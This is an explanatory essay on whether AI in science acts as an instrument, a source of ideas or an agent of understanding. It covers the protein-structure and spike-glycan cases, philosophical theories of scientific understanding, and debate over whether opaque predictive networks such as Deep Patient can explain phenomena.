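# AI as a microscope for science or as an agent that understands

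## Three roles for AI in science: instrument, source of ideas and agent

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, search for new materials, design experiments and find patterns in more data than anyone could read. Much of this work succeeds in the ordinary sense that the answers are right. Whether anyone understands nature better as a result, and if so who, is a separate question. AI might serve as an instrument that lets people see what they could not see before, as a source of surprising results that people then work out, or as an agent that comes to understand a subject itself. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how to tell these roles apart and how much the differences matter.

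### The oracle

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) starts from a thought experiment about an oracle that always correctly predicts what a particle collision will produce, which compounds a reaction will yield and what a given protein does. Such an oracle would transform science and technology, but Krenn and his co-authors, mostly physicists and chemists, think that scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

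In an older version of the story, from the physicist David Deutsch's 1990s book chapter *The Theory of Everything*, an extraterrestrial visitor hands over the oracle. Engineers give it the design of a spaceship and the details of a test flight, and it predicts that the ship will explode on take-off. It cannot provide a better design or a way to prevent the explosion. To fix the ship, the engineers have to understand how it was supposed to work. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments, but that people would need theories as much as before. He adds that people already have an oracle of this kind, the physical world, which gives the result of any experiment they carry out but no explanation.

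Part of Deutsch's argument is now out of date. A program that proposes thousands of designs and checks each one against a reliable predictor may well arrive at a ship that does not explode, without anyone knowing why it works. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe something close to that. A search program produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational wave detectors, instruments that pick up faint ripples in space and time. The researchers could confirm by calculation that the designs were more sensitive than existing ones, but after half a year of analysis they still could not say why. Prediction plus search can evidently do some of the engineering that Deutsch thought required explanation, but it left these physicists without a general principle to use on the next instrument.

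In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) calls the wish to understand an AI's conclusions instinctive, but asks whether people can understand them or even need to.

### Prediction, discovery, explanation and understanding

The oracle is useful because it separates prediction, discovery and explanation, which usually occur together. Prediction is saying what will happen. In Deutsch's example, a person who memorises a formula for the positions of the planets can calculate far more positions than any archive lists, but knows no more than before about why the planets move as they do. Discovery is finding something that nobody had found, such as a particle or a material. Explanation is saying why something happens, as general relativity explains gravity by the curvature of space and time.

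Scientific understanding is, roughly, grasping why a phenomenon occurs well enough to use the explanation in new situations, though philosophers differ on what that requires. A theory can explain a phenomenon even if nobody has read it, but understanding always belongs to someone. The use of AI in science therefore raises the question of who has that understanding.

A simulation is a calculation that starts from rules people already have. In a molecular simulation, the rules are formulas for the forces between atoms. The computer uses them to work out how every atom moves over a tiny step of time, then repeats this many millions of times. A neural network starts from data instead. It is a web of simple calculations, loosely modelled on connected nerve cells. Training strengthens or weakens the connections until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Because people don't write the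 rule in themselves, they may not know what it is even after training.

A model is opaque when its users get an output but do not know the steps or reasons behind it. People often call such a model a black box. Simulations can be opaque too, and Stuart writes in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* that Paul Humphreys's work on simulations led philosophers to worry that AI may hinder new, good explanations. Interpretability is the set of methods for finding out what a trained neural network represents and how it computes its outputs.

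AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is the best-known candidate for a real oracle. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues classed it as one. They expected it to change biochemistry but held that it did not directly provide new understanding, though it might later help people gain some. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reaches a similar conclusion, that the results are impressive but offer little understanding. Neither judgement disputes the value of the predictions, for which DeepMind's John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

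The label depends on the question, though. A program that gives only a protein's shape reveals little about how a chain of amino acids finds that shape, but a researcher who wants to know what the protein does can reason from the prediction. Max Planck Research (2024) makes this point about black boxes in biology, where a researcher looking for a protein with a certain function needs to understand why the structure works but can often do without knowing how the AI found it. In physics, the magazine argues, a black box undermines the goal itself.

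### Where the three roles come from

Krenn and colleagues wanted to know how computers could contribute to understanding as well as to prediction. They reviewed the literature and asked dozens of scientists in biology, chemistry and physics how computers had led them to new ideas. Because the answers are anecdotes from people who already worked with advanced computation, they can show that this happens but not how often.

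Krenn and colleagues sorted the stories by a standard from *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, by the philosophers of science de Regt and Dieks (2003), which ties understanding to theories whose consequences scientists can recognise without exact calculation. The team liked this theory because it let them judge understanding by what scientists could do with a new idea and ignore how the scientists had come by it.

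This standard excludes two kinds of success that often make news. One is rediscovery, the recovery of a law or concept that scientists already knew. A neural network trained on astronomical data recorded from Earth recovered Sun-centred coordinates, and another program recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of observations of planets and moons. In each case the builders knew what they were looking for and could have unintentionally built in part of the answer, for instance through how they represented the data. The makers of the gravitation program did have to assume several symmetries and other physical laws. This objection seems right, though rediscovery is still a sensible first check on a method. It is weak evidence of how the method will perform where nobody knows the answer.

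Discovery fails the standard for a different reason. Krenn and colleagues imagine that a computer finds the best material yet for storing energy. The material might revolutionise batteries, but chemists would gain no new understanding of chemistry if they could not use the principles behind it in other contexts without further computation.

### The three roles

These exclusions leave a classification by who does what. Krenn and colleagues call computation a computational microscope when it gives people information they cannot yet get from experiments. Their main example concerns the spike protein, which the virus SARS-CoV-2 uses to enter human cells. Biologists already knew that the sugar chains, or glycans, covering the spike help to hide the virus from the immune system. In *Beyond Shielding*, Casalino, Gaieb and colleagues (2020) asked what else the glycans do. They built a model of about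 1.7 million atoms, containing the whole spike, a membrane and the surrounding water, and simulated the spike's motion for several microseconds.

One part of the spike has to swing up before the spike can attach to ACE2, the receptor on human cells. In the researchers' simulations, a sugar, or glycan, at site N234 reached into the gap beneath the raised part and propped it up, and another at site N165 helped steady it. When the team deleted both sugars from the model, the raised part moved about much more. In laboratory tests, spikes without the N165 sugar bound to ACE2 at about 90 per cent of the usual level, and spikes without the N234 sugar at about 60 per cent. A control spike with the moving part locked down did not bind at all. The simulations never showed the raised part dropping all the way, so the conclusion that the sugars hold the spike open rests on both the increased movement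 in the simulations and the binding tests.

The computer contributed a very long record of where atoms went. People spotted the two sugars in it, guessed at their function, decided to delete them and devised the laboratory test. Krenn and colleagues count the case as new understanding because it changed how scientists think about glycans and suggested ways to analyse such systems without the full computation. Rommie Amaro and Elisa Fadda, who oversaw the spike project, are among the 40 scientists in the survey, so that claim of wider influence may rely partly on their own account, although the binding results do not.

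A resource of inspiration, or artificial muse, produces a surprising result that people turn into an idea. In one of the survey's examples, researchers computed how ammonia molecules would pack under high pressure. They found a stable structure with alternating layers of NH<sub>2</sub> and NH<sub>4</sub>, rather than the dense arrangement of ordinary ammonia, NH<sub>3</sub>, that they might have expected. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry, and chemists can now apply the idea to other matter under pressure without running a simulation.

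Surprises can also come from overlooked links in the scientific literature, formulas simple enough to read, the behaviour of programs left to explore a problem, or the inside of a trained model. In the survey's stories, it was usually a person who noticed the odd result. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues knew of an AI that had hinted at a relation in the mathematics of knots, which mathematicians later proved, but of none that had led people to a new concept by finding an overlooked pattern in scientific data.

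An agent of understanding would take over the human part in both of these roles, generalising from observations and applying concepts to new phenomena itself. Krenn and colleagues found no such system in the literature or in their respondents' accounts. They proposed a test for one, in which the machine has to teach a person. Two years later, Max Planck Research still described this level as not yet reached. Both findings apply only to the systems that existed at the time.

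The phrase is also easy to confuse with "AI agent". *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* adopts a definition of an AI agent as a program that carries out tasks on its own for a user, planning the work and choosing tools. This definition concerns only what a program does, so a program could meet it by running a laboratory for a month without understanding why any experiment came out as it did. A system that did understand the results might only answer questions.

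| Role | What the AI supplies | What people must still do | Who ends up understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational microscope | Data on things that experiments cannot yet reach | Find the pattern, explain it, test it and apply it elsewhere | People |
| Resource of inspiration | A surprising result, a readable solution or a model to look inside | Notice what is odd, work out the reason and generalise it | People |
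| Agent of understanding (none found in 2022) | An explanation that it can itself apply to new cases | Check the explanation, and learn it if they want to understand too | The AI, and any people it manages to teach |

Krenn and colleagues warn against treating the roles dogmatically. They are not exclusive, and one program can fill more than one of them.

### Two senses of "microscope"

In Krenn and colleagues' scheme, the microscope is mainly simulation, a usage older than their paper. Lee, Hsin and colleagues (2009), in *Discovery Through the Computational Microscope*, used the phrase "computational microscope" for simulations of proteins with mechanical functions. The review *Biomolecular simulation* (2012) used it for the same technique, applied to molecular mechanisms too small or too fast to observe easily. The scientist looks at the simulated molecule, and no neural network need be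 involved. The spike simulations, for example, ran on formulas for the forces between atoms.

Microscope AI is interpretability researcher Chris Olah's proposal to train a network to predict, then look inside it to learn about the world from what it has picked up. Evan Hubinger described the idea in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and warned that this was his own interpretation of Olah's thinking. The post uses Google Translate as an example. People who type in a sentence and read the translation are using it as a tool or an oracle. A microscope would be an interface that gave people access to all the knowledge of language implicit in the program, and the translations would hardly matter.

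Krenn and colleagues classed this kind of inspection as a resource of inspiration. Their examples include the network that recovered Sun-centred coordinates, which researchers found in its internal representation, and a study of what AlphaZero had learned about chess. On their evidence, Olah's kind of microscope had not yet revealed a new concept, and they called extracting unknown concepts the most important challenge for the future.

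Simulations and trained networks can also mislead in different ways. People who run a simulation know its rules but can worry about whether they are accurate. Casalino and colleagues addressed this by repeating part of their work with different force formulas and a different starting structure, and the N234 sugar again moved into the gap. A researcher using a trained network first has to find out what rules it has learned, and then whether the world works that way too.

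By 2026 Krenn himself had doubts about this route. He and Champion write that it is unclear whether looking inside a machine is the most effective way to gain new understanding. People find out what a colleague knows by asking, not by examining the colleague's neurons, so Krenn and Champion would rather build AI systems that can teach.

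## What philosophers mean by scientific understanding

Krenn and colleagues judged AI by one of several philosophical accounts of understanding, whose requirements differ. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science worked on explanation and left understanding aside, largely because of Carl Hempel. He and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular conditions at the time. For example, we can explain why a pipe burst on a cold night from the law that water expands when it freezes and the conditions that the pipe was full and the temperature fell below freezing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* credits this early work, and the reaction to it, with structuring later debate about explanation.

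Anyone can check an explanation of this kind much as they would check a proof, regardless of whether they find it illuminating. Hempel wrote in 1965 that words such as "comprehensible" "do not belong to the vocabulary of logic", because they refer to the psychological or pragmatic side of explanation. On this view, understanding was a mental by-product that might follow once the scientific work was done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces his distrust partly to the common idea at the time that understanding was a feeling, often one of familiarity. He had a point, since people can have that feeling about a bad explanation and lack it about a good one.

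Later philosophers answered that Hempel had conflated two meanings of "pragmatic". *Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) points out that the word can mean subjective, but it can also mean usable for some purpose. Whether a physicist can use a theory to work out how a gas will behave is a fact about the physicist, but other people can test it.

Henk de Regt went further in his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* and argued that scientists must understand a theory before they can explain anything with it. To apply a theory to a phenomenon, they have to build a model, which means deciding what to leave out and which approximations will do no harm. Neither the theory nor the data settles those decisions, so they take judgement that only people who can work with the theory have.

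The argument assumes that explanation is itself an aim of science. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* notes that an empiricist can deny this and value explanations only as a means of getting the observations right. Such an empiricist has little reason to want more than Deutsch's oracle.

### Causes and unification

Hempel's account also had trouble as an account of explanation. When the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. One can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the way light travels. One can just as validly deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres tall.

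A natural reply is that explanations have to follow causes. The pole blocks the light, and the shadow does nothing to the pole. The physicist Lord Kelvin held a strict version of this idea long before Hempel. His test of whether we understand a subject in physics was "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" Wesley Salmon developed the modern causal-mechanical account, which requires the processes and entities in an explanation to be real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts him with Hempel, whose theory concerns only the logical form of an explanation.

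The other main answer to Hempel was unification. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science adds to understanding when it reduces the number of separate facts that people have to accept without explanation. His example was the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. The same few assumptions explain how a gas's pressure varies with its volume, how fast it diffuses and how much heat it can hold. In Philip Kitcher's view, a science unifies its subject when scientists can derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns of argument.

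Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, treated causation and unification as two grand traditions. Theorists from the two traditions can agree about a case but value different things in it. A causal theorist values kinetic theory because molecules actually strike the walls of a vessel, while a unificationist values it because it ties many facts together. More recently, Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed a view related to unification, that understanding is a kind of compression. Someone who understands a subject has a compact representation from which they can recover the details, rather than a long list of them.

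Neither tradition covers everything that scientists do. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) compares nine fields, from theoretical physics to psychology. It finds causal explanation in all of them except mathematics, but also explanations by function in biology and engineering, and explanations by the shape of a network in neuroscience. Hempel's deduction from laws appears only in theoretical physics. The evidence comes from short sketches rather than a systematic survey, but it makes a single pattern for all explanations look unlikely.

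### Grasping a correct explanation

A correct explanation does not produce understanding unless someone grasps it. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) uses a standard example in which an adult tells a child that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child then knows why the house burned but does not understand why, because the child cannot say how faulty wiring sets fire to a wall.

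On Michael Strevens's account, a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it. His slogan is "No understanding without explanation". This captures what the child lacks, but it depends heavily on what "grasp" means. Strevens originally treated grasping as a basic relation between mind and world that nobody can analyse further. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023), a book about using one quantum system to learn about another, calls this unsatisfactory and offers two alternatives. One is to use cognitive science to find out what happens when people grasp something, perhaps by studying the mental models they reason with. A student who has grasped the physics of oscillation, for instance, has a mental model of something like a pendulum. The other is to adopt de Regt and Dieks's idea of intelligibility.

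### De Regt and Dieks's two criteria

De Regt and Dieks defined understanding as something scientists can do rather than a feeling they have. De Regt restated their two criteria in his 2017 book, and philosophers now mostly quote that version.

- **Criterion for understanding phenomena:** scientists understand a phenomenon P if and only if there is an explanation of P which rests on an intelligible theory T and respects two basic values, empirical adequacy and internal consistency.
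- **Criterion for the intelligibility of theories:** a theory T, in at least one of its representations, is intelligible for scientists in a context C when they are able to "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

Empirical adequacy means that the explanation fits what people observe. When Krenn and colleagues set out the criteria for AI, they required only that an intelligible theory of the phenomenon exist. De Regt and Dieks's 2005 version said the theory must also meet the usual logical, methodological and empirical requirements, without which a vivid but false theory would pass.

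Intelligibility is the value that scientists place on the qualities that make a theory easier to use. It depends on the scientists as well as the theory. According to *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2024), de Regt reads Erwin Schrödinger as holding, in the early days of quantum mechanics, that only theories people can picture in space and time are intelligible. Wolfgang Pauli thought that Werner Heisenberg's much more abstract version would also become intelligible once physicists got used to it. For de Regt and Dieks, pictures, mechanical models and unification are all tools that can make a theory usable, but none is required.

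Passing the test about exact calculations shows that a theory is intelligible, but a theory that fails may still be intelligible in some other way. Mieke Boon, another philosopher of science, would prefer a broader test of whether people can reason with the theory to solve relevant problems.

### Heating a gas

De Regt and Dieks's favourite illustration is a gas in a closed vessel. In kinetic theory, the gas is a huge number of molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls, and the pressure is the combined push of those impacts. Heating the vessel makes the molecules move faster on average, which is what a rise in temperature is. Faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure goes up. A physicist can reason through this in a few seconds without using any numbers.

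If the molecules in a gas double their speed, each impact pushes twice as hard and there are twice as many impacts per second, so the pressure quadruples. The molecules' kinetic energy also quadruples. Pressure is therefore proportional to average kinetic energy, and so to absolute temperature. Heating a thin gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by 10 per cent.

Now suppose someone else has never heard of molecules but has an accurate table of measured temperatures and pressures for this vessel. They look up 330 kelvin and read off the pressure. Their answer may be more accurate than the physicist's, because the measurements reflect small effects that the simple theory ignores.

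When conditions change, the physicist can use the same picture to work out whether the pressure will rise or fall, while the owner of the table has to measure again. If the vessel shrinks to half its size, the molecules travel less far between walls, so they strike more often and the pressure rises. If the molecules attract one another, they hold back those about to hit the wall, and the pressure is a little lower than the simple rule predicts.

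*Analogue Quantum Simulation* raises the objection that this reasoning only looks free of calculation, because the physicist must have done the calculation at some point, or at least have in mind how kinetic energy depends on temperature. Physicists probably do learn this way, but the criterion concerns what they can do afterwards.

A person can also see by reading down the table, without exact calculation, that pressure rises with temperature. So the ability to anticipate results cannot be the whole difference between the table and the theory. The table fails the criterion for phenomena, which also requires an explanation.

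The account has since grown beyond theories. Neuroscientists, for example, have many models but hardly any fundamental theories, so de Regt and colleagues suggest replacing "theory" in both criteria with "representation", which can be a model, a simulation or a diagram. An astrophysicist might understand a simulated star by picturing how it develops and seeing which assumptions produce which results. The change makes it easier for a computer model to count as intelligible, so whether the model provides understanding depends more on whether it explains the phenomenon. De Regt and colleagues say that the statistical models psychologists fit to data are good at description and prediction but may lack explanatory depth.

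### Does the explanation have to be true?

The simple version of kinetic theory is false because it treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, while real molecules have size and do attract. If understanding requires a true explanation, it is not obvious that the physicist with the vessel understands anything.

de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, concludes that the crucial condition is intelligibility and not truth. Scientists use idealised and even fictional models all the time, and he thinks an account of understanding should allow for what they do. Others, including Strevens, require the explanation to be correct. They can still make room for idealisation if the false parts concern things that make no difference to the result. At low pressure, the size of the molecules barely matters.

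A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to dropping truth altogether, because a just-so story, made up after the event to fit the facts, could still be intelligible, consistent and in line with the observations. De Regt excludes intelligent design on the grounds that nobody can use its principles to build specific explanations that fit the evidence, but the reviewer doubts that the loose principles of psychology and sociology, which de Regt accepts, are any better.

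A useful compromise is to say which kind of understanding someone has. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* distinguishes how-actually understanding, which needs a true explanation, from how-possibly understanding, which does not. Its example of how-possibly understanding is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which black and white stones sit on a checkerboard and a stone moves when too few of its neighbours share its colour. Even if stones move only when they are in the minority among their neighbours, the board separates into blocks of one colour. The model does not accurately represent a real city, so it cannot explain why Chicago was segregated in 1968, but it does show that segregation could arise without strong prejudice.

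The distinction matters for AI because a model can fit the data without reflecting how the phenomenon arises. Emily Sullivan's argument about opaque models depends on evidence that connects the model to how the phenomenon arises. Someone who thinks understanding requires truth will want that evidence before saying that anyone understands the phenomenon. On de Regt's looser view, a rule that people extract from a network might help them understand the phenomenon while they are still unsure whether the rule is true, provided that it fits the observations and they can use it to explain the phenomenon.

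### Knowledge or skill

Philosophers also disagree about what understanding is. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that it is a kind of knowledge. One of his reasons is that people can be wrong about whether they understand something, just as they can be wrong about what they know. Another is that someone can be right by luck without understanding. Someone who reaches the right explanation of a house fire by misreading a report about a different fire does not know why the house burned down, and Grimm would say that they do not understand why either.

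The child with the faulty wire is a problem for any simple version of this view, because the child does know the cause. Wei responds that knowing why something happened requires an explanation of it. Understanding why, in the ordinary sense, also requires an explanation of why that explanation works, for example that a current heats a damaged wire until the insulation catches fire. Wei adds levels above this because understanding comes in degrees. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may understand the orbit well enough for a classroom, but not for an astrophysics seminar.

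De Regt thinks the child lacks an ability. On this view, understanding climate change takes skills as well as the knowledge that carbon dioxide is warming the planet. De Jong and De Haro list some of these skills, such as making explanatory connections, giving clarifying examples and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Strevens thinks instead that people can do these things because they have grasped the explanation, so the ability is a sign of understanding rather than the understanding itself.

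The disagreement seldom matters in practice for humans, because people who can do all this have usually grasped the explanation too. A machine might be able to do it without grasping the explanation. If understanding is a skill, a program that reliably answers new questions of the right kind understands, however it works inside. Stuart applies a skill account to AI in much this way. If understanding is a state that produces the skill, the same answers are only evidence of understanding, and someone could reasonably ask whether the program got them in another way. The skill view has the practical advantage that people can test for the skill, but its proponents have to specify which skills count, because predicting pressures is a skill too.

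### One mind or a community

In Strevens's account, an individual understands by grasping an explanation. De Regt's criteria apply to scientists in a context, and the standards he has in mind are mostly those of a scientific community. In the early days of quantum theory, one group of physicists could find a theory intelligible while another found the same theory baffling.

A community's understanding can also be divided between groups. De Regt and colleagues describe two groups who study river deltas. Geomorphologists use the physics of water and sediment to work out when a fork in a river is stable, and geologists use old deposits to reconstruct how rivers jumped to new courses. Early this century, researchers recognised that an unstable fork is an important part of such a jump. But the two groups still have different questions, methods and background knowledge, and no general theory that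 both find intelligible. Each group understands part of the process, and whether "geoscience" understands the whole depends on whether understanding can be spread over people who cannot fully follow one another.

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, locate understanding in the community. Their article presents an argument rather than a study, and grew out of a December 2025 workshop of astronomers, philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists. They describe understanding as three connected capacities: characterising the features of a system, communicating them so that other people can rebuild them in their own minds, and, where possible, manipulating or controlling the system. The list comes from Angela Potochnik, who holds that science serves human minds.

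The words "where this is possible" are needed because astronomers cannot experiment on galaxies. They already know the basic forces that act in a galaxy, and their simulations reproduce what telescopes see very well. Ting and colleagues say that understanding how galaxies evolve also requires knowing which features matter, how large and small scales affect each other, and how a galaxy came to look as it does. For the same reason, they are unimpressed by programs that rediscover Newton's laws, which they think answer a question astronomers stopped asking long ago.

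Ting and colleagues nevertheless think that large, opaque AI models could extend what they call pragmatic understanding, the skill of using one's knowledge, tools and standards to reach scientific aims reliably. In their view, these models could become accepted as simulations did in astronomy. Twenty years ago, some astronomers dismissed colleagues who relied on simulations as not doing real theory. Simulations are now a normal part of the field, though researchers still check them against observations. The comparison is encouraging, but it is imperfect because astronomers know the rules of a simulation before they run it.

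### What an accurate opaque predictor would lack

Suppose engineers train a neural network on millions of measurements of gases in sealed vessels. The network returns the right pressure for any gas, temperature and volume, even for combinations that nobody has measured, but no one knows how it does this. It is far more useful than the table, and it would help with many of the new questions that the table's owner couldn't answer.

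For Hempel, explaining the pressure means deducing it from laws. The network predicts the pressure without explaining it, because its output is not deduced from any law that someone has stated. If physicists extracted a general law from the network and deduced the pressure from it, that would meet Hempel's requirements for an explanation.

Kelvin and Salmon would not be satisfied with a formula that links a gas's pressure to its temperature, because it leaves out whatever is pushing on the container's walls. To satisfy them, researchers would have to find something inside the network that corresponds to the motion of molecules and show that the match is real, or discover the mechanism some other way.

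The network falls short on the unification account, even though one program covers every gas. Friedman counted the facts that people have to accept without explanation, and the network adds a new one, that its outputs are right. It also doesn't give people a pattern of reasoning they can carry over from pressure to diffusion or heat.

Strevens would say there is no explanation here to grasp. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic would not help much, since it would explain why the program gave a certain number and not why the gas has that pressure.

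On de Regt's account, the network's predictions fit the observations, but there is no intelligible theory behind them. Physicists who used the network for years might learn to guess its answers in advance, and it might then count as an intelligible representation under the 2026 revision. Even then, like someone who knows the table very well, they could say that the pressure will rise but not explain why.

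The astronomy account is the most favourable to the network. Engineers could use the network to control a real vessel, and it characterises at least one feature of the gas extremely well. But sending a copy to another laboratory would communicate only the ability to get the same correct pressures, not a picture of the gas that colleagues there could rebuild in their own minds.

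## Whether an opaque predictive model can explain the world

Researchers already use opaque neural networks to forecast illnesses and earthquake aftershocks. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through such a model is a lack of evidence connecting the two, which she calls link uncertainty. It is natural to suppose instead that opacity is the main obstacle, because it is hard to see how anyone could use a model to explain why a patient fell ill if nobody knows how it reaches its answers. Whether Sullivan is right depends partly on what people mean by opacity and partly on what they expect of an explanation.

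### What people do not know about a trained network

Paul Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to rely on the result. A process can be opaque in this sense even if nothing about it is secret. Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that anyone with a copy of a network can look up the strength of every connection, even if there are billions. But they generally cannot say what those numbers mean for the disease or earthquake being studied.

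Kathleen Creel separates three things to know about a computation: the general rule that turns inputs into outputs, how the program carries out that rule, and what happened on one particular run. Someone who writes a program to alphabetize names knows the rule and can point to the lines that carry it out, though a faulty chip could still spoil a run. With a trained network, people usually know neither the rule nor how the connections carry it out, but they do understand the training. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write part of the training procedure themselves.

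Florian Boge distinguishes how a network learns from what it has learned. Nobody can follow the millions of small adjustments made during training, just as nobody can follow every step of a large simulation. Boge thinks not knowing what a model has learned is a problem peculiar to deep networks, which have many layers of connections. This problem also matters more to scientists. A doctor doesn't need to trace each adjustment, but would want to know whether a network that predicts diabetes relies on blood sugar or on how often the patient visits the clinic.

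### The argument for link uncertainty

Sullivan's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A model explains something only when people use it to answer a question, and the question of how the model works is different from the question of why something happens in the world.
2. People can often use a model to answer questions about the world without knowing how it carries out its steps.
3. They learn very little from a model, however, if they know nothing about it except its inputs and outputs.
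4. The makers of deep networks know more than that, because they know how they trained and tested the network and can find out roughly which features it relies on.
5. Equally opaque networks provide very different amounts of understanding, depending on how much evidence connects them to the phenomenon.

She concludes that what mainly limits understanding is link uncertainty rather than opacity.

She illustrates the second step with a climate model that has to compute factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can do this by keeping a running product or by repeatedly handing a smaller version of the problem to itself. A climate scientist can explain a weather pattern without knowing which method the program uses. Similarly, Schelling's model of segregation gives the same insight whether someone runs it on a computer or moves coins around a checkerboard by hand.

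Someone who knew only that Schelling's model turns mixed boards into segregated ones could not use it to explain segregation in terms of people's preferences. This is the limit in the third step. To show that networks stay within it, Sullivan points to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Researchers can use such a method to find out that a program for telling wolves from dogs has been relying on snow in the background.

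The fifth step relies on three networks that she treats as equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained one, Deep Patient, on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. When they tested its predictions of 78 medical problems on a subset of 76,214 patients, it improved predictive accuracy by 15 per cent. It did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. One of its makers, Joel Dudley, said "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

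Deep Patient was surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its makers suspected that routine screening for diabetes made the number of tests in a patient's record a poor predictor of the disease. This suggests that for other diseases the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Such a decision can be an excellent sign that someone is about to fall ill, but it does not cause the illness, so link uncertainty is considerable.

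A second network classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous, and its makers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Link uncertainty is much lower here because doctors already have extensive evidence about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so they can use the network's output to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The evidence has limits, since the makers trained the network mainly on white skin and it is unreliable on other skin.

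The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures each of one gay and one straight person, it picked out the gay person 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also acknowledged that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for a profile picture. The hormone theory does not explain differences in grooming. In Sullivan's view, link uncertainty here is vast, and the network's accuracy does not reduce it.

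The comparison is persuasive about link uncertainty but shows less about opacity. The three networks are alike only loosely, since nobody measured how opaque they were. And in the melanoma case, most of the understanding existed before the network. Sullivan anticipates the worry that the outside evidence provides all the understanding and the model provides none. She replies that people still use Schelling's model to explain segregation after testing it. She adds that even if models are only temporary tools, people could still learn about the phenomenon without learning more about how the model works.

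### How a possible explanation becomes an actual one

On its own, Schelling's model gave only a how-possibly explanation of segregation. To explain a real city, it needed evidence from outside the model about whether people have the preferences it assumes, whether they move house because of them, and whether some other cause, such as institutional racism, overrides them. William Clark tested the model against real populations in the early 1990s, many years after Schelling proposed it, and found limited support for preferences as an actual cause. None of this required learning more about how the coins move on the checkerboard. If the evidence had shown that institutional discrimination caused all segregation, the model would have worked exactly as before but would not have explained any actual city.

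Sullivan thinks Deep Patient could follow the same path. Suppose the network assigns a high risk of some disease to people with a certain combination of entries in their records. Researchers could check whether other statistical models find the same pattern. If they do, the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one network. Researchers could also follow patients for years to see whether the supposed cause comes before the disease. In a clinical trial, they could change the supposed cause and see whether fewer people fall ill. The trial is the strongest test, because a factor that accompanies the disease without causing it could pass the other two.

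How much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, argues that researchers weigh these consequences, at least implicitly, when they accept a model as a good enough guide to a phenomenon. A mistaken explanation of why patients die is more dangerous than one of why people read one news story after another, so explaining patient deaths requires a closer check of both the model and its connection to the world.

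### Is this explanation, or something weaker?

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, accept that link uncertainty limits understanding, but reject the further claim that people don't need to understand the networks better. They think the claim holds for understanding in a weak sense, such as knowing more about a subject and how parts of it are connected, or having useful hints about what to study next. But they think it fails for explanatory understanding, which requires something close to a correct explanation.

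One objection is that nobody can describe what a trained network computes as exactly as people can describe a factorial. A climate scientist can ignore how a program computes a factorial because everyone knows exactly what a factorial is. Even a network that reads handwritten digits from black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 possible inputs. People can recognise a seven when they see one, but they cannot write down a short rule that sorts all those pictures correctly. The network's own rule is too complicated to state, whereas Schelling's rule can be stated in one sentence.

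Saliency maps do not turn an opaque model's predictions into an explanation. Each map shows how small changes to one image would affect the model's output, and the map for another image may be quite different. Some widely used methods also produced much the same map after researchers had randomized the network's weights, so a convincing map may not reflect anything the network has learned.

The strongest objection concerns what Deep Patient explains. Sullivan uses it to answer how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records. Räz and Beisbart reply that this is a question about prediction. Schelling's model offers a possible cause of segregation, whereas Deep Patient's success shows only that the records contain enough clues to predict schizophrenia, without offering a possible cause. Räz and Beisbart seem to be right about this, which leaves Deep Patient further from an explanation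 than Schelling's model was before anyone tested it.

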